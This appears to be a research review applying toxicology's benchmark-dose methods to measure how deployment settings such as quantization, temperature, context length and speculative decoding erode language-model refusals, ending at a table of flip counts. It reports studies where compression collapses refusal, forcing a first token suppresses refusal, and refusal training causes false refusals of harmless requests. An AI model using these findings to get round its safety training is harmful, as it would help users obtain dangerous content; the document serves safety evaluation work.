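# Dose-response methods for measuring how deployment settings affect the safety of language models

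## What does it mean to treat a deployment setting as a dose?

A large language model is a program that generates text by repeatedly predicting what comes next. Before releasing one, a developer usually tests whether it will help people with weapons, fraud or malware. These tests use one configuration, with a set numerical precision, amount of randomness and prompt length. Other people then run the model in configurations that suit their hardware and budget, often ones nobody has tested. In *The Joint Effect of Quantization and Sampling Temperature on LLM Safety Alignment*, Prasad and Pal (2026) criticize safety evaluations because they "usually treat these choices as fixed implementation details".

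*Quality Is Not a Safety Proxy Under Quantization* (Kadadekar, 2026) tested six small, publicly downloadable models compressed with methods that are now routine, measuring both the quality of their text and how often they refused harmful requests. In the worst case, a Llama model with about a billion parameters, the refusal rate fell by 68 percentage points while the main quality score rose by about 8, so a check of quality alone would have missed this drop. At the three mildest levels of compression, however, no model's refusal rate moved by more than 3 points on the main judge's labels.

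So the amount of compression seems to matter, and toxicologists have long studied how harm grows with exposure and where to set a limit. A deployment setting is a choice an operator makes when running a trained model, such as its precision or its randomness. Treating a setting as a dose means measuring how far it departs from the tested configuration, then plotting the harm against that measurement.

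### How a model comes to refuse, and how testers count it

A language model writes one token (a word or piece of a word) at a time. At each step, it computes a probability for every token in its vocabulary. The software picks one, adds it to the text, and feeds the longer text back into the model.

After its first training, on a large amount of ordinary text, a model will continue a request for bomb-making instructions much as it would continue anything else. Developers therefore train it further on harmful requests paired with replies that decline them. This makes refusals more probable after harmful requests by adjusting the same weights (the billions of stored numbers that make up the model) that it uses for everything else, without adding a separate filter. The adjustment is fairly imprecise. According to *Refuse without Refusal* (2026), training on replies that explicitly state a refusal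 makes models turn down more harmless requests as well, while training on only the reasons for refusing gives the fewest false refusals at about the same level of safety.

Much of the difference between refusals and compliant answers shows up in the first token. *Forcing a Letter Suppresses Refusal* (2026) reports that in Llama-3.1-8B, a widely studied open model, "I" (as in "I cannot") opens the large majority of refusals and almost none of the compliant answers, which tend to start with "The" or "To". If "I" is only slightly more likely than "The" at that step, a small disturbance to the probabilities could turn a refusal into a compliant answer. This is the basic reason to suspect that settings chosen for speed or cost might affect safety.

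To measure refusal, testers send the model a fixed list of harmful requests, such as the commonly used AdvBench, and a judge labels each reply. The judge is either another language model or a set of rules that look for phrases like "I'm sorry". The refusal rate is the share of requests the model declines, and the attack success rate is the share it fulfils. If every reply must count as one or the other, the two rates add up to 100%.

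Mistakes by the judge matter most when they vary with the setting, because constant errors would mostly cancel out of a comparison. In Kadadekar's compression study, a second model relabelled 11,470 replies and agreed with the main judge on 89.9% of them. *Safety Under Scaffolding* (Gringras, 2026) tested six leading models inside the software that companies wrap around them to split up tasks or call tools. Using keyword rules instead of a judge model would have created, reversed or exaggerated four of five exploratory findings in that study. Kadadekar also found that the compressed models with the worst loss of refusal had begun to word their refusals in longer and more varied ways, a change that a keyword rule would misread.

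### Four settings that operators change

Quantization rounds a model's numbers so that each takes fewer bits to store. Eight billion weights take about 16 gigabytes at the usual 16 bits each and about 4 gigabytes at 4 bits, so the 4-bit version fits on a laptop's graphics card. Operators can also quantize the KV cache, which stores the keys and values of earlier tokens for the model to use while generating. The cache grows with every token of every conversation, so rounding it lets one machine serve longer conversations or more users.

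Temperature is a number that controls how randomly the software picks the next token. At zero, it always picks the most likely token, and at higher values it picks less likely ones more often. Operators raise the temperature to make replies more varied and less repetitive.

Context length is the amount of text in front of the model when it replies, including documents, earlier conversation and tool output. Operators let it grow because some tasks require a lot of text. An agent that searches the web and edits files, for example, accumulates text quickly. *When Refusals Fail* (2025) tested agents on harmful tasks with the context padded with up to 200,000 tokens.

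Speculative decoding speeds up generation by having a small draft model propose several tokens, which the main model then checks together. This takes less time than having the main model generate them one by one. The number of tokens proposed before each check is the speculation depth. The technique is common in the main serving programs. In *Speculative Decoding at Temperature Zero*, Kadadekar (2026) asked whether unsafe text from a bad draft model can get past the check.

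### The dose-response curve

A toxicologist tests a chemical's effects by giving different amounts of it to different groups of animals. One group, the control group, gets none. Some animals in the control group will fall ill anyway, and the proportion that do is the background response. Plotting each group's response against its dose gives the dose-response curve.

The response can be either yes-or-no or graded. *Benchmark Dose Modelling in a UK Chemical Risk Assessment Framework* (2026), from the UK government's advisory Committee on Toxicity (COT), calls yes-or-no outcomes "quantal" and graded ones "continuous". Whether an animal has a tumour is quantal, and the weight of an organ is continuous. Refusal is normally a yes-or-no outcome, but the distinction is less clear in agent tasks, because a model can carry out three steps of a harmful job and then refuse the fourth. *When Refusals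 Fail* labels such a run a refusal but still gives it partial credit for the harmful steps it completed.

*Benchmark Dose Estimation using a Family of Link Functions* (2016) gives a simple model for yes-or-no outcomes. If n subjects receive dose d, and each has probability R(d) of suffering the harm, then the number harmed, y, follows a binomial distribution with parameters n and R(d). The background response is R(0). Toxicologists can fit a curve to R(d) to estimate a benchmark dose, the dose at which harm has risen by a small amount chosen in advance. The subjects don't have to be animals. *Bayesian Model-Averaged Benchmark Dose Analysis Via Reparameterized Quantal-Response Models* (2014) defines R(d) as the probability of the effect in a "subject, object, or system".

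A language model also has a background response, which is its rate of unsafe replies before the setting is changed. In Kadadekar's speculative-decoding experiments, a Llama model with 3 billion parameters refused 79% of the AdvBench requests when it ran without a draft model, so its background response is 21%. Two Qwen models in the same experiments refused 97% and 98%, so their backgrounds are 3% and 2%. If the Llama model later gives 22% unsafe replies at another setting, that setting accounts for at most one percentage point of the 22%.

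| In toxicology | In a test of a language model | Fit |
|---|---|---|
| Animal | Prompt | Poor: prompts are not a random sample |
| Strain of animal | Model | Good: sensitivity differs between models |
| Dose of a chemical | Distance of a setting from the tested configuration | Poor: more is not always worse |
| Control group | The same prompts in the tested configuration | Better than with animals |
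| Background response | Rate of unsafe replies in the tested configuration | Good |
| Adverse effect | Unsafe reply | Partial: the label depends on a judge, and a reply is not yet an injury |

### Where the match is poor

The animal row is the most problematic because the binomial formula assumes that chance decides which subjects are harmed. At temperature zero, chance may play no part. When Kadadekar repeated the experiments with new random seeds, all 12,018 matched outputs were byte-for-byte identical. In that case, running the same hundred prompts a thousand times would add no information beyond the first run. The only remaining uncertainty would be about which prompts are on the list, and people write those prompts to probe for weaknesses rather than drawing them at random from what users ask.

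At high temperature, by contrast, a model may refuse a prompt on one run and answer it on the next. *The Instability of Safety* (2025) reports that for Llama 3.1 8B, the share of prompts with inconsistent results rose from 5.1% at temperature zero to 23.6% at temperature 1.0. The 5.1% also shows that temperature zero does not guarantee identical runs on every system. Replies to the same prompt are like animals from the same litter, which share a good deal but can meet different fates. If a tester takes ten replies to each of 100 prompts, an interval that treats the 1,000 replies as independent subjects will usually be too narrow.

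Testing with prompts has one large advantage over testing with rats, because a tester can send the same prompt at every setting and see which replies changed, whereas a rat that dies at the highest dose cannot also serve in the control group. *Safety and accuracy diverge across deployment conditions in clinical large language models (2026)* used this advantage by putting the same 200 medical questions to 34 models under each deployment condition. To keep the comparisons paired, the study estimated uncertainty by resampling whole questions, with the same resampled lists for every model and condition.

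The comparison between mouse strains and language models holds up well. One strain of mouse can tolerate a dose that kills another, and models differ at least as much. *Alignment Collapse Under KV Cache Quantization* (2026) reports that when researchers lowered the precision of the KV cache, refusal collapsed at 6 bits in a Qwen model but not until 2 bits in Llama and Gemma models. A limit derived from one model could therefore be useless or dangerous for another. Toxicologists also have to extrapolate from mice to humans, but the tested model is usually the one people will use. Researchers still have to extrapolate from test prompts to real users.

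Deployment settings don't fit the usual idea of a dose, which is an amount of a substance, such as a milligram of lead, where zero means that none is present. Using fewer bits per number reduces precision instead of adding anything. Temperature has a natural zero, but that may not be the configuration the developer tested. There is also no way to convert bits into degrees of randomness, and harm may not rise with the dose. In Prasad and Pal's experiments on nine models, cutting the weights to 4 bits left the attack success rate unchanged or lowered it for seven of them. Whether "dose" is still the right word depends on how one defines it for each setting, and on whether the curve may slope downwards.

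Finally, an unsafe reply does not necessarily lead to injury. A test measures how often a model fails when it gets a harmful request. *How Should AI Safety Benchmarks Benchmark Safety?* (2026) argues that estimating real-world risk requires multiplying that rate by how common such requests are and by how much damage a failure does. A benchmark provides neither of those numbers. Toxicologists face a similar gap between hazard in the laboratory and exposure outside it, but they routinely measure exposure.

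### How far has anyone taken the idea?

Researchers already use the term "dose", though mostly for things other than deployment settings. *Which Words a Model Fears* (2026) uses it for a measured push to a model's internal activity along a direction tied to refusal. Across eight models, larger pushes produced larger changes in refusal, with an estimated probability of 0.99 or more that the response always moved the same way. This is a very clean dose-response relation, but the push is something experimenters apply to study the model, not a setting that operators normally change.

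*Alignment Backfire* (2026) uses the proportion of alignment in a system of several interacting models as its dose. It tested whether a curve with a bend at 50% fit the data better than a straight line, found that it did not, and concluded, "There is no safe dose". That conclusion is too strong, because testing for a bend at one chosen point gives little evidence about bends elsewhere.

Bhandari and Wade (2026), in *Steering Under Compression*, come closest to the mathematics of a benchmark dose, perhaps unintentionally. They too push on a model's internal activity, to change the sentiment of its text or the length of its reasoning, and they do it at three levels of numerical precision. They find the push at which each version's curve reaches a preset level of effect, and compare the versions at those pushes rather than at equal ones. Benchmark-dose work centers on the same step of choosing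 a response and using the curve to find the dose that causes it. But here the experimenter wants the effect, precision is only a background condition, and neither outcome concerns safety.

Gringras borrows from medicine rather than toxicology. One way of splitting up tasks lowered measured safety by 7.3 percentage points, which the paper also expresses as a "number needed to harm" of 14, or about one additional failure for every 14 test items (1 divided by 0.073 is 13.7). This measure is easy to understand for readers who think in terms of individual cases, but it compares only two conditions, so it doesn't produce a dose-response curve.

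The closest attempt on a real deployment setting is Kadadekar's work on speculative decoding. The study tested depths of 1, 3, 5, 8 and 12 tokens "to expose dose-response curvature" and fitted a logistic regression of the safety label on depth. In a run with a 70-billion-parameter Llama model, the slope was 0.000, with an interval from −0.001 to +0.001. The study did not set a benchmark response or compute a benchmark dose, and with a slope that flat, there would have been no benchmark dose within the tested depths.

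A search up to early December 2026 found no paper that computes a benchmark dose for any deployment setting of a language model. Researchers have, however, published the counts needed to calculate one, sometimes for many settings. Prasad and Pal cover 161 combinations of model, precision and temperature, with about 322,000 replies. For now, anyone who wants a benchmark dose for a bit-width or a temperature has to calculate it from data that others collected for a different purpose.

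## How do toxicologists estimate a benchmark dose?

Toxicologists developed the benchmark dose to replace the no-observed-adverse-effect level (NOAEL), the traditional starting point for safety limits. To find a NOAEL, they compare harm in each dosed group with harm in the control group and take the highest tested dose with no statistically significant difference. They divide that dose by an uncertainty factor, often 100, to get a limit for people.

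### What is wrong with the NOAEL

A NOAEL has to be one of the tested doses. If a study uses 10, 50 and 250 milligrams and harm first appears at 250, the NOAEL is 50, even if 200 milligrams would have been harmless. If harm already appears at the lowest dose, the study has no NOAEL. In *A New Method for Determining Allowable Daily Intakes*, Crump (1984) imagines a company in this position that has to pay for a second two-year study, which only confirms the dose-response curve from the first.

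The NOAEL also depends very little on the shape of the curve. Two chemicals can have the same NOAEL even if harm rises steeply above that dose for one and barely rises for the other. Which dose to call the NOAEL is also partly a matter of opinion. In *Use of the benchmark dose approach in risk assessment*, guidance for the European Food Safety Authority (EFSA), Hardy, Benford and colleagues (2017) give the example of ractopamine, a veterinary drug on which two expert bodies reached different decisions.

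The NOAEL's worst defect is that small studies tend to give higher "safe" doses. Suppose a chemical raises the rate of liver damage from 10% to 30%. In a study with 10 animals per group, the typical result is 1 damaged liver in the control group and 3 in the dosed group. Chance alone would produce a gap that large more than half the time, so the dose passes as a NOAEL. With 100 animals per group, the typical result is 10 against 30. Chance alone would produce a gap that large in fewer than one in a thousand studies, so the same dose counts as harmful. A manufacturer who pays for the larger study therefore gets a stricter limit, which Crump calls a "topsy-turvy state of affairs".

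Finding no harm in a small group is also weak evidence of safety. If none of 10 animals falls ill, the true rate of illness could still be as high as 31% (the upper end of a 95% confidence interval), according to the US Environmental Protection Agency (EPA)'s *Benchmark Dose Technical Guidance* (2012). That upper limit is 17% for 20 animals and 7% for 50. In the simulations and reanalyses that the EPA cites, the response at a NOAEL was on average about 5 to 20% above the control rate.

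A finding of "no significant difference" on a list of 100 harmful prompts has the same defect. Say a model gives 3 unsafe replies in the tested configuration and 8 after an operator changes a setting. The rate has nearly tripled, but an ordinary comparison of 3% with 8% finds no significant difference. A paired comparison comes closer. If the same 3 prompts fail both times and 5 others fail only after the change, the exact test for paired data gives a p-value of 0.06, still above the usual cut-off of 0.05. With 1,000 prompts, a difference between 30 and 80 unsafe replies would be clearly significant. If a model gives no unsafe replies to 100 prompts, its true rate could still be as high as 3.6%, according to the calculation behind EPA's figures.

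### From a chosen response to a dose

Crump proposed an alternative to looking for a tested dose with no visible effect. The toxicologist chooses a small increase in harm, called the benchmark response (BMR), and uses all the data to estimate the dose that causes it, called the benchmark dose (BMD). Because the data are never exact, the estimate comes with an interval, from a lower bound (BMDL) to an upper bound (BMDU). In 1984 Crump used "benchmark dose" for what is now called the BMDL, and regulators still usually calculate limits from that lower bound.

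For yes-or-no outcomes, there are two ways to express an increase in harm. If P(d) is the probability of harm at dose d, and P(0) is the background response, then

added risk = P(d) − P(0)

extra risk = (P(d) − P(0)) / (1 − P(0))

Provided the dose never protects anyone, extra risk is the probability that it harms a subject who would be unharmed at zero dose. For the Llama model with a background of 21%, an extra risk of 10% means that a tenth of the remaining 79% becomes unsafe, which raises the unsafe rate to 28.9%. An added risk of 10% would raise it to 31%. For a model with a background of 2%, the two measures give nearly the same rate (11.8% and 12%). Both EPA and EFSA prefer extra risk.

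The next step is to choose a formula for P(d). Three common ones are:

Quantal-linear: P(d) = g + (1 − g)(1 − exp(−b·d))

Weibull: P(d) = g + (1 − g)(1 − exp(−b·d^k))

Log-logistic: P(d) = g + (1 − g) / (1 + exp(−a − k·ln d)), with P(0) = g

In all three curves, g is the background response. In the quantal-linear curve, b sets how quickly risk rises with dose, and at low doses the extra risk is close to b times d. The Weibull curve adds a shape parameter, k, and reduces to the quantal-linear curve when k is 1. When k is greater than 1, risk stays low at low doses and then climbs. In the log-logistic curve, a shifts the curve towards lower or higher doses, and k controls its steepness.

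When k is below 1, both of the curves that use it have an infinite slope at zero dose, so the benchmark dose can come out implausibly small. EPA therefore advises modellers to consider keeping k at 1 or above, unless the data clearly support a lower value. None of these formulas describes how a chemical acts in the body. EPA calls dose-response modelling without a biological model "largely a curve-fitting exercise", and the same would be true of fitting these curves to data from a language model.

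To fit a curve, software looks for the parameters that make the observed counts most probable. If x of the n animals at dose d are affected, that group contributes a factor of P(d)^x · (1 − P(d))^(n − x). The likelihood, L, is the product of these factors, and the parameters with the highest L are the maximum-likelihood estimates.

Once the software has fitted the curve, the benchmark dose follows from algebra. Setting the extra risk equal to the BMR removes g from the equation and leaves

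Quantal-linear: BMD = −ln(1 − BMR) / b

Weibull: BMD = (−ln(1 − BMR) / b)^(1/k)

Log-logistic: BMD = exp((ln(BMR / (1 − BMR)) − a) / k)

### A worked example

The counts in this table are invented. Four groups of 100 rats each receive a different dose of a chemical, and the table shows how many rats in each group develop a liver lesion.

| Dose (mg/kg) | Rats affected, of 100 | Share unaffected | Natural logarithm of that share | Affected according to the fitted curve |
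|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 5 | 0.95 | −0.051 | 5.1 |
| 10 | 12 | 0.88 | −0.128 | 11.8 |
| 20 | 18 | 0.82 | −0.198 | 18.0 |
| 40 | 29 | 0.71 | −0.342 | 29.1 |

Under the quantal-linear curve, the share of unaffected rats is (1 − g)·exp(−b·d), so its logarithm falls linearly with dose, with slope −b. Here the logarithm falls by 0.291 between 0 and 40 mg/kg, so b is roughly 0.291 / 40 = 0.0073. The maximum-likelihood fit, which uses all four groups, gives b = 0.00731 and g = 0.051. The benchmark dose for a BMR of 10% extra risk is therefore −ln(0.9) / b = 0.1054 / 0.00731 = 14.4 mg/kg, a dose that no group received.

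The BMDL comes from asking how much steeper the curve could be before it fits the counts badly, because a steeper curve reaches 10% extra risk at a lower dose. For each steeper value of b, the software readjusts g to get the best fit still available and compares the resulting likelihood, L, with the maximum, Lmax. Crump takes the lower bound where

2·ln(Lmax / L) = 1.645² ≈ 2.71

At that point the observed counts are about 3.9 times less probable than under the best curve. The number 1.645 cuts off the top 5% of a normal distribution, so the result is a one-sided 95% confidence limit. In the example, the search stops at b = 0.00987. That curve predicts about 4, 13, 21 and 35 affected rats, which is more than were observed at the high doses but still plausible. Its benchmark dose, 10.7 mg/kg, is the BMDL. The same search among flatter curves stops at b = 0.00485 and gives a BMDU of 21.7 mg/kg.

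The NOAEL for these rats is 10 mg/kg, because the 12 lesions at that dose do not differ significantly from the 5 in the control group, while the 18 at the next dose do. This is close to the BMDL of 10.7 mg/kg. If the same percentages came from 1,000 rats per group, even the lowest dose would differ clearly from the control, so the study would have no NOAEL. The BMDL would rise to 13.0 mg/kg, because the additional data would rule out some of the steeper curves. Crump wanted larger studies to produce higher limits in this way.

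The lower bound accounts only for chance variation in this experiment, not for differences between rats and people, and it is valid only if the quantal-linear curve has the right shape.

### Why ten percent?

For yes-or-no data, the BMR is usually 10% extra risk. COT traces EFSA's use of this value to 2005, when the agency recommended it for chemicals that cause cancer by damaging DNA. In 2009, EFSA made 10% its general default for yes-or-no outcomes and 5% its default for continuous ones, such as organ weight. In an example from Hardy and colleagues, the fitted background is 8.7. A 5% increase gives a response of 9.14, which the curve reaches at a dose of 21.5, and the BMDL is 18. The 5% is calculated from the fitted curve's background, which can differ slightly from the control group's average.

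EFSA has since dropped the fixed 5%. Its current *Guidance on the use of the benchmark dose approach in risk assessment* (More, Bampidis and colleagues, 2022) keeps 10% for yes-or-no data but recommends setting the BMR for a continuous outcome at the point where a change becomes harmful. If experts cannot justify such a value, they should not base a health limit on that outcome.

EPA objects to percentage changes for a different reason. A 5% change may be trivial for a measurement that varies widely between healthy animals but alarming for one that hardly varies. When nobody knows what change is harmful, EPA uses a change equal to the control group's standard deviation. For yes-or-no data, EPA wants every assessment to report the dose for 10% extra risk so that chemicals can be compared, but it says 10% is "not a default BMR" for setting limits.

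The case for a BMR of 10% is mostly statistical. It is near the smallest increase that an ordinary animal study can detect, so the curve rarely has to extend far below the data, where curves that fit the data well can disagree. In Crump's reanalysis of birth defects in rats exposed to ethylenethiourea, three curves that fitted well put the dose for 10% extra risk at 16.4, 17.1 and 17.9 mg/kg. For an extra risk of one in a million, the same curves gave 9.4, 4.2 and 0.59 mg/kg, a sixteenfold spread. EPA (2015) said that a BMR of 1% might be the extremely conservative choice, but warned that it would probably lie far below the observable range and make the result depend on the choice of model.

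Statistics alone cannot determine how much harm matters. EPA accepts a benchmark response (BMR) of 5% or lower for clearly serious effects and one above 10% for early warning signs. It also says that the BMR need not be large enough for the study to detect as a statistically significant difference. Reproductive studies, which examine whole litters, often support a BMR of 5%, and studies of human populations typically use 1%.

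The choice of risk level matters more when the dose-response curve is shallow. For botulinum toxin, which has a steep curve, Crump's lower bounds on the dose for 10%, 5% and 1% extra risk were 0.029, 0.027 and 0.025 nanograms, so the choice would make little difference. For hexachlorobenzene, a fungicide that caused rib anomalies in rat fetuses, they were 17.4, 8.5 and 1.7 mg/kg, so moving from 10% to 1% cuts the starting point for the limit by a factor of ten.

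Regulators divide the BMDL by uncertainty factors to set a limit, so choosing a BMR of 10% does not mean they would accept harm to one person in ten. Using the BMDL directly as the limit would mean accepting something close to that. The statistical reason for 10% is also much weaker for language models, because a rise of one percentage point is only half an animal in a group of 50 rats but 50 replies in a run of 5,000 prompts. A tester who can measure a 1% increase has to justify the BMR as a judgement about harm, and 10% more unsafe replies to requests for weapons instructions would be hard to justify.

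### Choosing a curve and judging the result

EPA and EFSA agree that benchmark doses are better than NOAELs, but they calculate the BMDL differently. Under EPA's 2012 guidance, an assessor fits several curves and rejects any that have a goodness-of-fit p-value below 0.1 or visibly miss the data at low doses. If the remaining curves give similar BMDLs, the assessor uses the one from the curve with the lowest Akaike information criterion (AIC). The AIC equals −2·ln L plus twice the number of fitted parameters, so a curve must fit noticeably better to justify an additional parameter. If the BMDLs differ a lot but their range still seems reasonable, the assessor may use the lowest. EFSA combines eight curves by Bayesian model averaging, which weights each curve by how strongly the data support it. COT reported in February 2026 that EPA still preferred to select a single curve.

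Both agencies use the BMDL as the point of departure, the dose from which they calculate a limit. Hardy and colleagues recommend always reporting the whole interval, because the ratio of BMDU to BMDL shows how precisely the study located the benchmark dose. In the invented rat study the ratio is 21.7 / 10.7, or about 2, which is very good. More and colleagues want experts to reconsider using the BMDL if

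- the BMDU is more than 50 times the BMDL,
- the BMD is more than 20 times the BMDL,
- the BMD is less than a tenth of the lowest dose above zero, or
- none of the curves fits well enough.

More and colleagues admit that these cut-offs have no theoretical basis and that nobody has tested them systematically. A ratio of 50 is generous, since an interval from 1 to 50 mg/kg gives little information about where harm begins. The interval's lower end may still be useful as a cautious limit. More and colleagues also advise against raising the BMR afterwards to get a narrower interval. If the BMDL is unusable, they suggest considering the most likely value of the BMD, and using a NOAEL only as a last resort.

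### How many doses, and where?

A study needs enough doses to show the shape of the curve. EPA asks for at least as many dose groups as the curve has parameters, and EFSA's method needs at least four groups, including the control, unless the assessor uses information from earlier studies. Testing a language model at 16, 8 and 4 bits per number gives only three groups.

The placement of the doses matters as much as their number. More and colleagues expect a reliable curve when the groups show at least three distinguishable levels of response: one like the control, one near the top and one in between. If every dose above zero gives the same high response, the whole rise happened below the lowest nonzero dose, and the benchmark dose could be just under that dose or thousands of times smaller. Adding subjects to each group would not help, so the experimenter has to test lower doses.

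A simulation that EPA describes compared designs for studies of birth defects. The narrowest intervals came from designs in which two doses raised the response above background and one of them was near the BMR. In these designs, doubling the group size from 10 litters to 20 gave almost no benefit. The worst designs had only one dose with a raised response, and that response was far above the BMR. For a language model with a 3% background and a BMR of 1% extra risk, a well-placed setting would produce about 4% unsafe replies. A tester who goes straight from the original configuration to one where the model has almost stopped refusing would miss that setting.

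Even a well-spaced study gives no benchmark dose if the response does not rise. EPA requires a statistically or biologically significant trend before anyone fits a curve. More and colleagues consider the method general enough for other fields, provided that the response is monotonic, meaning that it never reverses direction as the dose increases. All eight of EFSA's curves for yes-or-no data can only rise, so none of them can fit data from a setting that makes a model safer at low doses and more dangerous at higher ones.

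## What should be counted as the dose and as the response in a language model?

Before fitting a curve, a tester has to decide which number goes on each axis. Milligrams per kilogram of body weight is a good measure of dose in a rat study because zero means no exposure, a higher number means more exposure, the experimenter can give any amount in between, and 10 mg/kg means roughly the same thing for one rat as for the next. The four deployment settings share these properties to different degrees.

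| Setting | True zero? | Does more always mean more exposure? | Values in between? | Same meaning across models? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Quantization | Yes, the original numbers | Only within one rounding method | Few, because bits are whole numbers | No |
| Temperature | Only if the control runs at zero | Yes | Any | No, it depends on how narrowly a model refuses |
| Context length | Yes, no added text | Yes, for one kind of text | Almost any | No, it depends on what the text contains |
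| Speculation depth | Yes, no draft model | Yes, for one draft model | Whole numbers only | No, it depends on the draft model |

Temperature shows why the last column is a problem. The software divides each token's score by the temperature before turning the scores into probabilities. If the score for "I" is g higher than the score for "The", the odds in favour of "I" at temperature T are exp(g/T) to 1. At a temperature of 1, a lead of 2 gives odds of about 7 to 1, and a lead of 4 gives odds of about 55 to 1. The same temperature is therefore a much larger exposure for a model that refuses by a narrow margin.

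Choosing the zero point of the dose scale can also be a problem. If a developer tested at temperature 0.7 and dose is measured as distance from that setting, then 0.2 and 1.2 count as the same dose even though they differ from it in opposite directions. The simplest solution is to run the control at temperature zero and use the temperature itself as the dose.

Context length has a clear zero if the tester counts only the tokens added to the request. But 10,000 tokens of an encyclopaedia are a different exposure from 10,000 tokens of conversation about explosives. Similarly, in speculative decoding, five tokens from a good draft model are a different exposure from five tokens from a bad one. In theory, the standard check gives the same distribution of text at every draft depth (the number of tokens drafted at a time), so depth would not be an exposure.

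### A dose scale for rounding

Uniform rounding to b bits replaces each number with the nearest of 2^b evenly spaced levels. In *Alignment Collapse Under KV Cache Quantization*, the distance between neighbouring levels is the range of the numbers (the largest minus the smallest) divided by 2^b − 1. Expressing that distance as a share of the range gives a relative step size that depends only on the number of bits:

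d = 1 / (2^b − 1)

This dose scale is a proposal, not an established measure. Two bits give four levels separated by three steps, so each step covers a third of the range. Every number moves to its nearest level, so the rounding error is at most half a step. The original model has a dose of zero.

| Bits | Levels | Dose d | Largest rounding error, as a share of the range |
|---|---|---|---|
| 8 | 256 | 0.004 | 0.2% |
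| 6 | 64 | 0.016 | 0.8% |
| 4 | 16 | 0.067 | 3.3% |
| 3 | 8 | 0.143 | 7.1% |
| 2 | 4 | 0.333 | 16.7% |

On this scale, the usual test points are unevenly spaced. Going from 8 bits to 4 adds 0.063 to the dose, while going from 3 bits to 2 adds 0.19. No format lies between 4 and 3 bits, so a benchmark dose of 0.1 would not match any format an operator could choose.

Measurements of the rounding error support the scale d, except at 2 bits. *Alignment Collapse* recorded the mean squared error in the KV cache at each bit width. In Mistral-7B, the square root of that error grew 4.0-fold from 6 bits to 4 and 2.0-fold from 4 bits to 3, close to the 4.2-fold and 2.1-fold growth in d. From 3 bits to 2, it grew only 1.7-fold while d grew 2.3-fold, so d overstates the exposure at 2 bits.

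The scale also applies only to evenly spaced levels, and the levels in floating-point formats are closer together near zero. In the same study, two 8-bit floating-point formats made a Qwen model fulfil 7% and 30% of the requests it had previously refused, compared with 0.2% for uniform 8-bit rounding.

### Does the size of the rounding error determine its effect?

The step size determines how large the rounding errors can be. It is a good dose only if errors of the same size have similar effects. In *Is 4-Bit Quantization More Than Noise to a Chat Model's Safety Behaviour?*, Kaya (2026) tested this on the weights of three chat models with 3 to 4 billion parameters. The main comparison was between each original model and a copy converted to 4-bit, with both always choosing the most likely token.

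In one condition, Kaya fixed the opening of each reply to 562 harmful requests, and the model continued from there. In the other, the model wrote the whole reply to 400 jailbreak prompts, which are requests worded to get around a model's training. A judge model labelled whether the content of each reply did what the prompt asked. The table shows the change in the rate of compliant replies at 4 bits, in percentage points.

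| Condition | Qwen2.5-3B | Llama-3.2-3B | Qwen3-4B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fixed opening | +6.2 | 0.0 | −1.6 |
| Model writes the whole reply | −2.3 | −10.3 | +3.8 |

Only two of these shifts, +6.2 for Qwen2.5-3B and −10.3 for Llama-3.2-3B, were statistically significant after correction for multiple tests, and they were in opposite directions. The Llama model fulfilled 45.0% of the jailbreak prompts at full precision and 34.8% at 4 bits. The two models received nearly the same dose as measured by relative error, since rounding changed a typical block of weights by about 9% of its size in both.

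One explanation is that any disturbance of that size pushes Qwen2.5-3B towards compliance and Llama-3.2-3B towards refusal. To test this, Kaya subtracted the original weights, W, from the rounded ones to get the rounding error, E. Adding other errors of the same size to W then produced several kinds of comparison build:

- one in which every error had the opposite sign (W − E),
- three in which the errors were shuffled among neighbouring weights, and
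- three in which random numbers from a normal distribution replaced the errors.

The six shuffled and random builds shifted Qwen2.5-3B by an average of +0.4 points and Llama-3.2-3B by −1.1, neither significantly different from zero. Reversing the signs of the real 4-bit build's rounding errors shifted Qwen by −3.0 points and Llama by +3.7, both in the opposite direction from the real build. Neither reversed shift is statistically significant alone, but each differs clearly from the real build's shift. The direction of the effect therefore seems to come from the particular pattern of rounding errors.

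The evidence is weaker for Llama. Its three shuffled builds shifted by −7.3, −1.0 and −6.0 points, an average of about half the real effect. Kaya estimates that up to a third of the Llama shift would remain regardless of the error's sign. Six random builds per model also give only a rough estimate of the usual effect of random errors.

### A clean curve that operators cannot use

Kaya then multiplied the real error E by a number a and tested the builds W + aE. The model is unchanged at a = 0 and has the full 4-bit error at a = 1.

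| a | Qwen2.5-3B, fixed opening | Llama-3.2-3B, whole reply |
|---|---|---|
| −1 | −3.0 | +3.7 |
| 0.5 | +2.7 | −5.8 |
| 1 | +6.2 | −10.3 |
| 2 | +10.7 | −17.8 |

The response was close to a straight line in both models, with slopes of +4.6 and −7.2 points per unit of error. Within one model, a works well as a dose because it has a true zero, a clear order and any number of values in between. At half the real error, Llama's ability to predict ordinary text had barely changed, but the share of jailbreak prompts it fulfilled had already fallen by 5.8 points. However, operators can't choose a, because nobody distributes a model with half its rounding error. Nor can a be raised to represent a 3-bit build. That build rounds each weight again on a coarser grid, so a weight that 4-bit rounding pushed up may now go down, and the error is not 2.1 times the 4-bit error at every weight. The straight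 lines therefore give little evidence about what happens between 4 bits and 3.

Builds with the same number of bits also behaved differently. Kaya's standard format and AWQ, a method that uses sample text to decide how to round, both use 4.5 bits per weight once the stored scaling factors are included. AWQ reproduced most of the Qwen shift (+4.8 points) but not the Llama shift (+1.0). At 5.0 bits per weight, a version of the standard format with more scaling factors shifted Qwen2.5-3B by +4.1 points, while Q4_K_M, a popular format for running models on laptops, shifted it by −1.2. The size of the shift did not consistently increase with the loss of predictive ability either. MXFP4 lost the most predictive ability but left Qwen2.5-3B's rate almost unchanged in the fixed-opening condition.

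"Four bits" is therefore an incomplete description of a dose, like "four milligrams" with no chemical named. A benchmark dose in bits could apply to only one model and one rounding method, and even then the curve might change direction between bit widths. EFSA's curves could not fit the rate for Llama-3.2-3B, because they rise and the rate falls.

Step size may still predict how far a model's behaviour is likely to move, even if it can't predict which way. The six shuffled and random builds ranged from −2.5 to +2.7 points for Qwen2.5-3B and from −7.3 to +6.5 for Llama-3.2-3B. A tester could therefore use builds instead of prompts as the subjects of an experiment, making many builds at each step size and measuring the proportion that become less safe by more than a chosen margin. That proportion might rise steadily with d even when individual models move in both directions. Direction may matter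 less with very coarse rounding, since all eleven models in *Alignment Collapse* lost roughly half of their refusals or more at 2 bits per number in the KV cache.

### Counting net changes or individual flips

The response needs to be defined as carefully as the dose. *Alignment Collapse* uses the conditional flip rate, the share of requests refused in the original configuration that the model fulfils after the change. Extra risk has the same denominator but a different numerator, and Kaya's counts for Qwen2.5-3B with a fixed opening show how much that difference matters.

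| | Harmful at 4 bits | Not harmful at 4 bits | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Harmful at full precision | 68 | 33 | 101 |
| Not harmful at full precision | 68 | 393 | 461 |
| Total | 136 | 426 | 562 |

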